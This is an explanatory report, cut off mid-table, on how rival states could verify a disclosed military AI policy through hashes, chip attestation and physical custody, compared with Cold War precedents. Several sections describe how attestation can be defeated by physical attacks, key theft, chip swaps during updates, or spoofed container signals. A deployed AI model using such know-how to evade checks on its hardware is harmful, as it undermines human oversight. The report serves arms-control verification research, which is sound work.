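# Neutral hosting and joint guarding of hardware that runs disclosed military AI

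## Why a rival would want to guard the computers themselves

Neutral hosting and joint guarding are two proposed ways for a state to show a rival which program its military AI is running. The state first discloses how the AI will decide in some dangerous situation, then gives up sole control of the computers. Either a third country keeps them (neutral hosting) or people from both sides watch them together (joint guarding). No state has announced such an arrangement for military AI. The ideas come from nuclear arms control and from recent designs for checking what civilian AI data centres do.

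In this report, the deploying state is the state whose forces use the AI, and the inspecting state is the rival that wants proof. The disclosed policy is the decision procedure that the deploying state has committed to run, including its rules and any model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves). The guarded site is the room, building or container that holds the computers. The host is the state on whose territory the site stands, and the custodian is whoever controls physical access to the hardware.

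### A promise about software

Arms inspectors have mostly worked with things they can measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Software emits nothing comparable. An article in Lawfare gives the example of two drones that have the same cameras and AI chips but run different code, so that one waits for a human to pick each target and the other does not.

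Inspecting a weapon's code doesn't show that the weapon will still run that code later. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, thinks in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find such an inspection much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the code proved clean, a modified version "could be uploaded quickly afterward". Altmann instead proposes checking after the fact. Each side would record its attacks, deposit fingerprints of the recordings with an international body, and hand over the recordings some months later. That may well work for deciding whether a human controlled a past attack, but it doesn't help a government that must judge now whether a rival's missiles still follow the rule it was shown last year.

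A state has more reason to secretly swap in a more aggressive program when war is near. In a quiet year it gains almost nothing from the swap, because it is unlikely to have occasion to use the program. Let *p* be the chance of war in the coming weeks, *g* the value of the more aggressive program if war comes, *d* the chance that the rival notices the swap, and *c* the loss to the state if the rival does. Swapping benefits the state when *p* × *g* is greater than *d* × *c*. With invented values of *g* = 100, *c* = 20 and *d* = 0.5, the state keeps its word while *p* is 0.01 (1 against 10) and breaks it when *p* reaches 0.3 (30 against 10). The loss *c* probably also falls in a crisis, since the main penalty for breaking an agreement is losing the agreement. An inspection on a calm day therefore tests the state's honesty when it has little to gain by cheating.

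Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips and consider fitting it to drones. They call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can take the approved chip out when a conflict starts. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede that a state could break such a commitment at any moment. They think the arrangement might still hold if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other reneges. But that requires each side to be able to tell when the other has swapped a chip.

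Physical custody therefore has a fairly modest purpose. It has to keep the deploying state from breaking its promise secretly, but it need not make the state keep the promise forever. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification regimes arose where undetected cheating would have been catastrophic for rivals and they had no other way to detect it. A rule about when to launch missiles closely fits that description.

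### An example: State A and State B

The later steps use an invented example in which State A discloses a policy to its rival, State B. Under the policy, A's AI withholds missile strikes on B unless three kinds of sensor all indicate that A has been hit. The AI runs on one rack of 72 AI chips, with a second rack as a spare. Fibre-optic cable 3,000 km long connects the racks to A's command post. A updates the program every 30 days.

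B cares a great deal about small details of this program. Suppose that each of the three kinds of sensor wrongly reports a hit on one day in a thousand, and that the errors are independent, which is rarely quite true of real sensors. All three would then err on the same day about once in 2.7 million years. Changing the rule from "all three" to "any one of the three", which might take a single word in the source code, would produce a false alarm that permits a strike about once a year.

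The hardware is ordinary by current standards. NVIDIA sells a rack of this size, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), 36 general-purpose processors and 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory. The 30-day rhythm is also realistic. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the US Department of War asked for the latest AI models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A military with that deadline will not accept a scheme that freezes its software for years, so B has to be reassured again about twelve times a year.

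### Fingerprints of a program

B first needs a way to specify exactly which program it has accepted, and a hash provides one. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash. One common function, SHA-384, returns 384 bits, which can be written as 96 letters and digits, whether the file holds one sentence or many terabytes of model weights. Changing "all three" to "any one" in A's program would change about half of the bits in its hash. Since there are more possible files than possible hashes, some different files must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Anyone who still worries about this can use several hash functions side by side, as Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

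A hash also lets A commit to something it keeps secret. A can show B the rules in full but hand over only the hash of the weights. If A later opens the weights to an agreed check, B's experts can recompute the hash to see whether A has produced the same file. If the secret is easy to guess, such as an alarm threshold between 1 and 100, B could hash all hundred possibilities and look for the match. To prevent this, A would usually attach a long random string to the secret before hashing it, and reveal the string only with the secret.

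All this concerns files. B can use a hash to identify what A promised to run, but not to find out what A's computers are running now.

### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Remote attestation is meant to close that gap. A chip produces a signed report of what software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check that report. Cloud computing companies offer this to customers who do not want to trust the companies' administrators. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version in AMD's server processors, and other makers' versions work in much the same way. It would work as follows for A and B.

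1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key *k* from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When A starts its program, a small separate controller on the chip, the secure processor, computes the hash *h* of what it is loading.
3. B sends a fresh random number *n*. Without it, A could answer with an old report from before a swap.
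4. The secure processor puts *h* and *n* into a report and signs the report with *k*.
5. B checks the signature with the public key and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. If they hold, a genuine chip's key signed the report.
6. B compares *h* with the hash of the disclosed policy.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standard on the subject, names these roles. The chip is the attester and its report is evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. B would be both verifier and relying party. NVIDIA builds its racks in a similar way. Its *Switch System Attestation View* describes an earlier 72-chip system in which each reporting component has a private key that only it holds, with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA advertises this kind of protection across the whole Vera Rubin rack.

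Even when every step works, the report only identifies the program and doesn't show B how the program behaves. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the hash of a program that contains a back door, without revealing the back door. B therefore has to study the disclosed policy before it accepts the hash.

The chip's report may also miss what is loaded after startup. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), AMD's design measures only what the chip loads at the start, while Intel's can also record components that arrive later. If A's program fetches terabytes of weights after it has started, the report covers them only if something hashes the weights too. The report also doesn't show where the chip is, so a genuine chip somewhere in A could be running the disclosed policy while the chip that controls the missiles runs something else.

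### The key in the rival's building

B's check establishes that somebody who has the key *k* signed the report, and B has to assume that only the secure processor has it. Any other party that obtained *k* could sign a report that would pass B's check, for any program it chose or for no program at all.

The chip that holds *k* is in A's building. The AMD design, Asad and colleagues explain, protects against a cloud company that controls the software, but relies on that company not to attack the chip itself. The cloud customers who normally use this technology can accept that, because a cloud company has a reputation to lose and little to gain from one customer's data. B cannot safely make the same assumption about A, because A keeps the hardware and its honesty is in question.

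Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated the commercial secure processors of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, a notice of work published in October 2025. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel and AMD both exclude active physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. A state's laboratories would have more money and time than a university's, and they would own the machine.

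Better chips are one possible answer. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that would detect tampering and wipe the signing key before anyone could read it. They want it to withstand state-level attackers, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are a good starting point, because chip makers rush to market and prepare for attackers weaker than governments.

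B would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of verification features inside chips, and inspecting a finished chip for hidden flaws is very hard. If the manufacturer is a company in A, A's government might be able to pressure it into providing a certificate. Even if somebody solved all of these problems, A could still unplug the chip just before a war and connect another, and B would get no warning from the original chip if nobody requested a report from it.

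### Controlling who can touch the machine

The alternative is to control who can touch the machine. If B, a neutral state or an international body shares the keys to the room, A cannot open the rack or secretly replace it. The custodian checks the hardware, watches the agreed program being loaded, closes the rack with seals meant to show if anyone opens it later, and either stays or returns to inspect it.

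Custody supplements hashes and attestation but cannot replace them, because a guard looking at a rack cannot tell whether the program inside contains "all three" or "any one". Attestation identifies the program on the assumption that nobody has attacked the chip, and the guards give B a reason to believe that assumption. Rezabek and colleagues take a similar approach for commercial customers. They tie each attestation report to a known data centre, which they treat as a disinterested third party that protects the chips because a scandal would cost it more than an attack could earn. B has no such assurance about a rival's military base, which is why it would want guards whom A does not command.

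An older plan leaves the machine with its owner. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, and that anti-tamper techniques then prevent changes to the inspected code. This is less intrusive than putting foreign guards in a command system, but it gives the owner unlimited time alone with the protective device, which was also the problem with attestation.

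These proposals were written mostly for civilian data centres, so applying them to military AI extends them. Baker and colleagues deal with uses of thousands of chips over several months, a scale at which companies train large models and serve them to the public. State A has only 144 chips, including the spare rack. Aarne and Petrie say their report concentrates on data centres and call the use of their hardware in military systems quite speculative.

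Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, they expect the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons to go only from "very limited" to "limited". They are most pessimistic about mobile devices in sensitive uses. A's rack is sensitive but does not move, so it falls somewhere between their two cases. That is a large part of the idea's appeal, because the decision is made in a room that people can guard instead of in the weapon. Harack and colleagues leave movable container data centres for militaries to future research.

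### What custody has to guard against

Whoever has custody of the computers has to guard against the program being replaced, the hardware being altered, orders reaching the forces by another route, secrets leaking, and the site being seized.

The discussion began with the threat that A would substitute a different program. A could do this in a crisis, but the monthly update is more convenient because the custodian expects new software and A has an innocent reason to touch the system. A can also use an update to rush B. If A says the old version has a dangerous fault, B must either approve the new one quickly or leave the old one in charge of missiles.

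Altering the hardware can defeat the checks on the program, because the hardware carries out those checks. Aarne and Petrie write that an attacker may compromise the devices during manufacture, divert them to a secret site, or tamper with them where they are installed. Guards at the site can deal with tampering there, but not with a flaw that was present when the devices arrived. A, in turn, has reason to worry that B's inspectors might add a listening device.

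Even a perfectly guarded rack running the disclosed policy would be irrelevant if A's missile crews took their orders from a second computer or from a general by telephone. Baker and colleagues draw a related distinction for data centres between checking a state's declared uses and checking that it has no undeclared ones. They can hope to find undeclared uses because they are looking for thousands of chips, but a second rack of 72 chips would be far easier to hide.

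Leaked secrets are mainly A's worry. In *Proving the Negative*, a paper on monitoring AI training, Daley (2026) warns that even sparse compliance data may reveal a good deal. A series of reports can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages can show how reliable a country's computers are. B could learn from an outage record for A's rack when A's missiles are least ready. It would be worse if B learned about the sensors, because under the disclosed policy B could hold back every strike by blinding just one of the three kinds. People walking through the room are probably a smaller danger. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector in a data centre would see the layout, equipment and cabling, but hardly anything secret. Information from the instruments and records is harder to contain, and Daley regards it as conjecture whether monitoring can prove compliance without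 revealing anything else when a hostile state is involved.

The host, B's guards, or an attacker who overruns both could seize the site. The new holder might copy the weights, try to send orders in A's name, or simply turn the rack off. No secure processor can prevent the last of these. Asad and colleagues state that the AMD design is not meant to keep a program running when an attacker controls the power. Because the disclosed policy withholds strikes by default, A could not launch while the rack was off, so B could disarm A's missile force by unplugging it. A will therefore want a way to launch without the rack, but this would also let orders bypass the disclosed policy, which B wanted the guards to prevent.

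## Choosing where the hardware sits and who guards it

A and B first have to agree on where to put the two racks, which largely determines who could seize them. In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy. The state that owns an embassy usually guards it, but the host state can still overrun it, restrict which people and equipment reach it, and listen for signals from it. Harack and colleagues think every verification scheme has to allow for these possibilities, even where they seem unlikely. An agreement on the site can make a seizure slower or more visible, but it cannot rule one out.

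Five arrangements seem worth comparing. B could post inspectors at a site in A. A neutral state could host the racks while both sides guard them. An international body could take custody. Each side could keep its hardware on the other's soil. Or A could put the racks in sealed containers and move them as it likes. In each case, A and B will want to know who can enter, who could seize the hardware, who could read its data, and how much control A gives up. Parts of these arrangements have precedents, but none involved a computer that ran a rival's weapons.

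### A site in A with resident inspectors from B

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty led to the best-known case of inspectors living beside a rival's military plant. Each side could post up to 30 people at one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city in the Urals, on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, the same day. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a similar missile that the treaty permitted. The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, and the United States opened it to inspectors in reciprocity.

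The inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet team at Magna worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and observed or inspected every vehicle that left. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and image any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20. They had to measure carefully because the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile canister and look inside.

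Monitoring at both plants lasted nearly the full term, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) dates its end to 31 May 2001. The American mission at Votkinsk then continued under START, a treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, the American system for imaging missiles inside their railcars. In March 1990 a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile rolled away from the American checkpoint, which Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point for the treaty. The two sides then agreed on technical changes to the system, which was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

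B would have to adapt these rules for A's racks. The Americans at Votkinsk watched for missiles leaving a factory, which were large enough to need a railcar, but B's inspectors would have to watch for anyone bringing in a replacement chip, which fits in a pocket. They would therefore have to stand at the door of the computer room instead of at an outer fence, search everyone who enters, and be present whenever A's technicians open a rack. This is more intrusive than anything the INF Treaty required at Votkinsk, although it covers one room instead of a whole plant.

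Occasional checks would not be enough either. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 canisters left Votkinsk in a year and inspectors opened eight at random. If ten of the 80 held SS-20s, the inspectors would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 10%. The United States could probably have accepted missing a single missile, because one more SS-20 would hardly have changed the military balance. B could not accept missing a single replaced rack, because that one replacement would be the whole violation.

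Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively in a data centre at first and return later for hardware changes, random checks or challenges. A's monthly updates would bring B's people back so often that permanent residence may be simpler, though it also brings a lot of dull work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans had to list every item they needed for Votkinsk on official documents, ship it to Moscow for checking, and then send it on more than 1,000 kilometres. A would surely want to examine B's cameras and instruments in the same way, and B would then want to re-examine them.

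A could seize a site on its own territory within minutes, but B would notice if A threw out its inspectors. An ambiguous interruption is harder to handle. If A's guards clear the room because of a fire alarm, B doesn't know whether there was a real fire or A used the alarm to swap the hardware. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a rule, for example that B treats the rack as unverified after any such gap until its experts have checked it again.

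A gives up less here than under any arrangement that moves the racks abroad. Its own technicians run the machine and its soldiers guard the base. But it can no longer open the rack unobserved, and it has to tolerate foreigners inside a command facility. The data stay in A, though B's inspectors might pick up a few details.

### A neutral state, with both sides guarding

Harack and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for hosting on neutral ground, which they call a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third state or an international institution runs the centre, while the deploying and inspecting states both verify its hardware and monitor the building. Layers of security checks give each state physical control, so in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Harack and colleagues would prefer a host that is not strongly aligned with either side.

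They designed the centre chiefly for checking computations that took place somewhere else. For A and B the procedure would be roughly this:

1. A runs its AI in its own data centre, whose equipment B has verified. Hardware there produces a stream of hashes of A's data, and both sides receive the hashes.
2. A sends the full records to the neutral centre in encrypted form. B sends its tests there, also encrypted.
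3. The neutral centre's computers compare the records with the hashes, to confirm that A has sent the true ones, and then run B's tests on them.
4. Both sides learn the result, but A does not see B's tests and B does not see A's records.
5. The centre deletes the records in a way that both sides can verify.

Larger workloads, including the development and everyday running of AI models, could also move to neutral ground. Records would then never have to leave the building for checking. The inspecting state would trust the centre more than one run by its rival, and there would be fewer sites to watch. A state that left the agreement would lose the computers it had placed abroad, which would make its commitment more credible. Rivals could move their computers there gradually and at the same pace.

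They think construction could plausibly start at once, but they know of no public and robust solution to the security problems, and opening the building to verification by two rivals makes these problems harder. They add that nobody believes any existing civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a competent state. Because both sides might fear a physical attack on the building, each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in it that can hold data. A centre used only for checking could be air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), but it is unclear how the two sides would then monitor the monitoring equipment. They call developing such centres, or discovering that they are infeasible, "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

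Much of this design would have to change if the centre ran A's missile policy. A check of last month's records can wait for repairs to the building, but A might need a launch decision at any hour. The centre could not be air-gapped, since sensor readings have to come in and permissions to launch have to go out. It also could not delete A's data after each session, because the weights would have to stay in the machine, in a foreign country, and fresh readings would arrive all the time.

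The physical rules would become dangerous for A as well. If both sides must agree to every entry, B can delay A's missiles by delaying its repair crew. B's right to wipe the memory is worse, because using it in a centre that runs A's missile policy would disarm A, while in a centre that only checks records it would destroy copies of files that A still has at home. A could perhaps let B withdraw its confirmation that the disclosed policy is running, but could hardly let B stop the policy.

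Harack and colleagues expect a neutral centre to give its host little if any diplomatic or military power, and they suggest using several centres in different countries to reduce that power further. This seems right for a service that checks records. But a host that could switch off A's missile force would have a lot of power over A, which would have to worry about every quarrel with it. A could put the spare rack in a second neutral country, but then both sides would have two foreign sites to guard. Harack and colleagues' point about commitment is also weaker at this scale. A state that keeps half of its AI computers abroad loses a lot by leaving, while A would lose two racks, which a large military could probably replace. The time A needs to put a substitute into service would be a more serious loss.

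The Sinai peninsula offers a useful precedent for supervising a working military installation. On 4 September 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw from the Giddi and Mitla passes, which an army would need to cross the desert. Under the compromise described in *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), Israel kept its electronic listening station near the passes, Egypt built one of its own nearby, and both stations stood in a buffer zone under United Nations (UN) control. American civilians watched over the stations and the passes. According to a document in the Ford Library, the agreement would not take effect until Congress had approved the American role.

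Each country could staff its station with up to 250 of its own technical and administrative personnel, with small arms for protection. It could replace people and equipment freely but had to give the UN force at least an hour's notice and travel by daylight, except to evacuate the sick and wounded or bring in doctors. UN soldiers escorted visitors only as far as the edge of the station, where the Americans checked that the visit followed the rules. The Americans also had to verify what kind of work was done at each station, and to report at once to both countries and the UN if a station was used for anything beyond visual and electronic surveillance. The agreement declared the stations' communication cables inviolable, and repair teams could work on them with four hours' notice and an escort.

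The United States could assign no more than 200 civilians to the task, and could withdraw them only if Egypt and Israel both asked or if it concluded that they were in danger or no longer needed. The mission began on 22 February 1976. In an early inspection its director found several forbidden weapons at the Israeli station, and the Israelis removed them before a second visit three days later. Over almost four years the Americans reported 90 violations, attributing 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. The other 21 involved unidentified aircraft or people. All were fairly minor, and a joint commission settled them. The Americans shut the system down on 25 January 1980, after the two countries made peace. It had cost $92.7 million.

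Two features of the Sinai rules would suit A's racks. A visit required notice and an escort, but the rival had no right to refuse it. Under such a rule, B's guards could watch A's repair crew but could not keep it out. The Americans also had no power to enforce the rules. Their task, as the CIA's *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* explains, was to alert all parties to apparent violations. Guards limited to that task would threaten A's missiles much less than guards who could shut down the racks.

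The comparison has limits. The Americans had to establish that a listening station was only listening, and they could see a forbidden machine gun. Their task did not include checking for changed code, which they could not have seen. The stations also gave warning to governments, which decided how to respond, so an interruption would have left Israel or Egypt less well informed but still able to fight. Neither country had to share what its station collected. A would want the same terms, but its rack would hold the weights and the launch rule as well as sensor readings. The host might tap the cables, and anyone who got close enough to the chips might try to read them. Vannoni also notes that lower-level officials on both sides were slow to cooperate, and that the Americans had much difficulty getting permission to mount radio relays on existing facilities. Such delays would matter more at a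 site that has to handle monthly updates. A further problem is whether a host can legally remain neutral while it houses a belligerent's command computer.

### Custody by an international body

A and B might distrust every available host country and prefer that an international organisation hold the hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes around the world, keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, for example, for member states whose normal supply has failed. The *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the French text of the IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan, sets out the terms. The two parties signed the agreement on 27 August 2015, and it came into force on 31 January 2017.

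Under this agreement the IAEA owns and controls up to 60 cylinders of low-enriched uranium, while a Kazakh company runs the storage facility with its own qualified staff. IAEA officials may enter at any time, subject to safety and security rules, though Kazakhstan may send an escort. Everyone else needs the consent of the IAEA's director general to enter, with exceptions for Kazakh regulators, the operating company's contracted work and emergencies. The operator must record each of these entries and report it to the IAEA. The IAEA may also fit its own locks and seals.

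The agreement also bars Kazakhstan from searching, requisitioning or confiscating the IAEA's property, and requires it to protect the store against intruders. The IAEA may install equipment to check that the store is safe from theft, sabotage and seizure by force. The agreement runs for ten years at a time, and a party that doesn't want to renew it has to say so a year before the term ends. If one party commits a serious breach, the other can end the agreement with a year's notice. Three arbitrators settle disputes, and appointing them takes two stages, each of which can last six months.

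The store went into operation on 10 December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had asked for any of the uranium when it was published. So the arrangement has kept the material in place, but it has not yet been tested by a state that urgently needs the fuel. The Times of Central Asia reports that when the first shipment arrived, the IAEA's acting head said the agency had never taken on a project so complex legally, operationally and logistically.

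A command computer would be much harder to look after than uranium cylinders, because it would hold secrets and need monthly updates, and a week's closure could leave a country unable to defend itself. The IAEA also owns the uranium, whereas A would still own the racks and depend on them. A procedure that gives a year's notice and allows months for choosing arbitrators would not help a government that has lost contact with its missile system. The body would need standing permission for A's technicians to enter and a duty officer who could settle a dispute within minutes.

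An international body doesn't remove the problem of the host either, because it has no army and its site has to be in some country, whose soldiers could seize it. It does provide a staff that belongs to neither rival. For B this may be worse than having its own people in the room, because B has to trust the body's competence and its resistance to pressure from A. A worries instead that an inspector on the body's staff might secretly work for B.

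Past treaties suggest that two rivals rarely choose this solution. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguished inspectors sent by the treaty's own members from inspectors who work for a new or existing institution. In treaties between two states, the members inspected each other in 95% of cases, and institutions carried out the inspections in 4.9%. In treaties among many states, the share for institutions was 47.4%.

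The researchers' explanation is that two states can manage to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and members find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They therefore recommend a new organisation for an AI treaty with many members. If only A and B are involved, the same data favour having B's own inspectors at A's site. If several rivals wanted assurance about A's missiles, they could hardly all keep guards there, and an institution would become more attractive. Harack and colleagues also think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together, though they take no position on whether an AI agreement needs one.

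These percentages show what governments chose, not what worked best, and the treaties mostly concerned things that inspectors could count or measure. The Sinai agreement is one exception to the pattern. It was between two states, but they relied on outsiders because they had just fought a war and neither trusted the other near the passes. A and B might also decide to rely on outsiders after a serious crisis.

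Andersson Sundén and colleagues also list ways in which AI differs from older subjects of inspection. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be a serious difficulty for a worldwide inspectorate, but less of one at a single site with a few dozen staff, where A and B could pay more. Another difference they list is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. The single site would have this problem too, and A's updates are even more frequent, at once a month.

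### Each side's hardware on the other's soil

A and B could also exchange hardware, so that A's racks stand in B and B's equivalent stands in A. B's soldiers could then guard A's racks, while A would hold something of equal value in return. Harack and colleagues discuss a related idea for civilian chips, in which the inspecting state controls a licensing system and the deploying state's chips stop working without a licence. They admit that this looks like a vulnerability, but point out that mutual vulnerability is central to nuclear deterrence, so states might accept something similar here.

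The analogy seems weak for A's missiles. Mutual vulnerability discourages an attack when the victim can still strike back. If B held A's racks, B could switch them off and attack a moment later, and A could not launch in reply. Because A could do the same to B, each side would have a reason to attack first in a crisis, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. B would also have unlimited time alone with chips that hold A's secrets, unless A kept its own guards around the racks, as at an embassy, and those guards would delay B's soldiers for perhaps an hour.

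An exchange might suit a system that A can do without, such as one that only passes warnings between the two governments. If the system controls weapons, an exchange leaves A with less control over it than any other arrangement would.

No state is known to have kept a working command computer in a rival's country. In the nearest precedent, two close allies shared physical control of weapons on one ally's soil. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces the history of 60 American-made Thor missiles in Britain. The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958, and the force was complete in April 1960. British crews operated the missiles at four main bases and their satellite stations, while American officers had custody of the nuclear warheads. A launch required both a British officer's key, which started the launch sequence, and an American officer's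 key, which armed the warhead. The two officers received orders through separate national channels, so each government had a physical veto.

Custody soon conflicted with readiness. The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles. Planners estimated that preparing a launch would then take 57 hours if the warheads were at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, it would take 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and the decision in May 1960 was to fit them. An American official told the US secretary of state that once a warhead was part of a missile operated by another country, the only real control the United States had left was one of the firing keys, and that Britain could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

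The keys themselves had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the problem in every missile. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways around the two keys as "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed the missiles without American consent. They consider it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. The two keys gave equal control on paper, but the British had more in practice because they supplied nearly all the people in the room. B should expect A to have the same advantage at a site where A provides all the technicians.

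The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 strained the arrangement. The head of Britain's Bomber Command brought 59 of the 60 missiles to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities, although American officers at the bases would have known. On 26 October Prime Minister Macmillan told President Kennedy that Britain was willing to let the UN immobilise the Thors during negotiations. There is no sign that Kennedy was interested. Macmillan asked Kennedy first, but a host with less regard for A might offer A's racks in a bargain without asking. Britain took the last Thors off station in August 1963.

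Britain and the United States both wanted the missiles to work and had a common enemy, whereas A and B are enemies. If B held one of two launch keys, A would have no deterrent against B. The two keys also controlled whether a missile would fire, not which program would make the decision. Requiring two keys can still be useful for opening the computer room or loading an update. If B refused an update, the previous version would keep running with its faults uncorrected.

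### A sealed container that A can move

All the arrangements so far put the racks at a known address, where they could be targeted. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest putting a small data centre into a standard shipping container. Containers are common and easy to move, and each can hold one or more groups of AI chips, such as A's rack. Experts from both sides would check the hardware together in a special facility, then close the container and start instruments that would reveal tampering. A could then take the container anywhere. Its messages to B would pass through A's own network, so B could not easily trace where they came from.

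B would receive a continuous signal that nobody had interfered with the container, but would not know where the container was. A could always cut the connection, but B would notice. The paper suggests a rule that any container out of contact for more than an agreed number of seconds has to come back for inspection. In a war, or shortly before one, this rule might cause trouble, because a damaged cable would oblige A to bring a command computer out of hiding just when A most needs to hide it.

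The paper calls the whole proposal highly speculative and lists three major problems. One is that the instruments might reveal the location they are supposed to conceal. B could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse at a known place and time, and see when the container's sensors register it. Strong vibrations travel through rock at about 6 kilometres per second, so if a sensor reacts 50 seconds after an earthquake, the container is somewhere on a circle about 300 kilometres from the source. A second earthquake leaves two possible points, and a third usually leaves one. With a timing error of a hundredth of a second, B would know each distance to within about 60 metres.

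A could defend itself by shielding the container, using less sensitive instruments, or blurring the times in their records. If the records gave times only to the nearest minute, the error could be up to 30 seconds, or 180 kilometres. B would then learn of an intrusion up to a minute late, but it might well accept that. The paper also suggests that only an agreed program, whose code A has studied closely, should process the readings, so that B sees the verdict but not the raw data. None of these measures is expected to be perfect.

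Repair is also a problem, because nobody may touch the hardware after it leaves the checking facility. A must either live with a broken chip or bring the container back. If 5 chips in 100 failed each year (an invented figure), a rack of 72 would lose three or four a year. One proposed remedy is to include spare capacity and design the AI to keep working, perhaps less well, as parts fail. A could update the software without opening the container, but B could no longer stand beside the machine and watch the loading.

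A political problem remains, because armed forces may refuse to provide a hash of every byte their computers handle, even if nobody could read the data from it. An agreement might then cover only less detailed information, which the paper suggests could still be useful. Its example is two states that mainly fear each other's development of new AI. They could develop models only in large data centres at known places and use the containers only to run finished models. If the agreement collapsed, each side's development centres would be exposed, but at least some of its containers would probably survive an attack, which gives the other side less reason to strike first. This is an advantage for A, whose racks would otherwise stand at an address known to B.

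The container works only if A may hide it, whereas rivals in arms control have long tended to promise each other not to hide things. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven treaty provisions that forbid concealment and ten that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance, all in treaties between two states. B would be relying on the instruments alone, with no staff at the site and no satellite pictures of it. If A's laboratories learned to imitate the instruments' signals, B might never find out. The container leaves A with nearly all its control but gives B weaker evidence than inspectors in the room would.

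### How the five compare

For a program that controls missiles, a site in A with resident inspectors from B looks the most plausible. B would have people at the site, and no foreign government could switch the program off. The main weakness is that A can end the arrangement at any time, though not without B noticing. The container would appeal to A if A feared an attack on a fixed site, provided B accepted the instruments. A neutral state or an international body seems better suited to work that can wait, such as checking records of past decisions.

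| Arrangement | Who can enter | Who could seize it | Who could read its data | What it costs A in control | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site in A, inspectors from B | A's technicians, with B's inspectors watching | A, within minutes but not secretly | A; B's inspectors might pick up details | Low to moderate: A cannot open its own rack unobserved | Votkinsk and Magna, 1988–2001 |
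| Neutral state, both sides guarding | A's technicians, after notice and with an escort; or only with B's consent, in the design by Harack and colleagues | The host | A; the host or B, by tapping cables or attacking the chips | High: the host could switch the system off, and so could B if it had a right to wipe it | Sinai stations, 1976–1980 |
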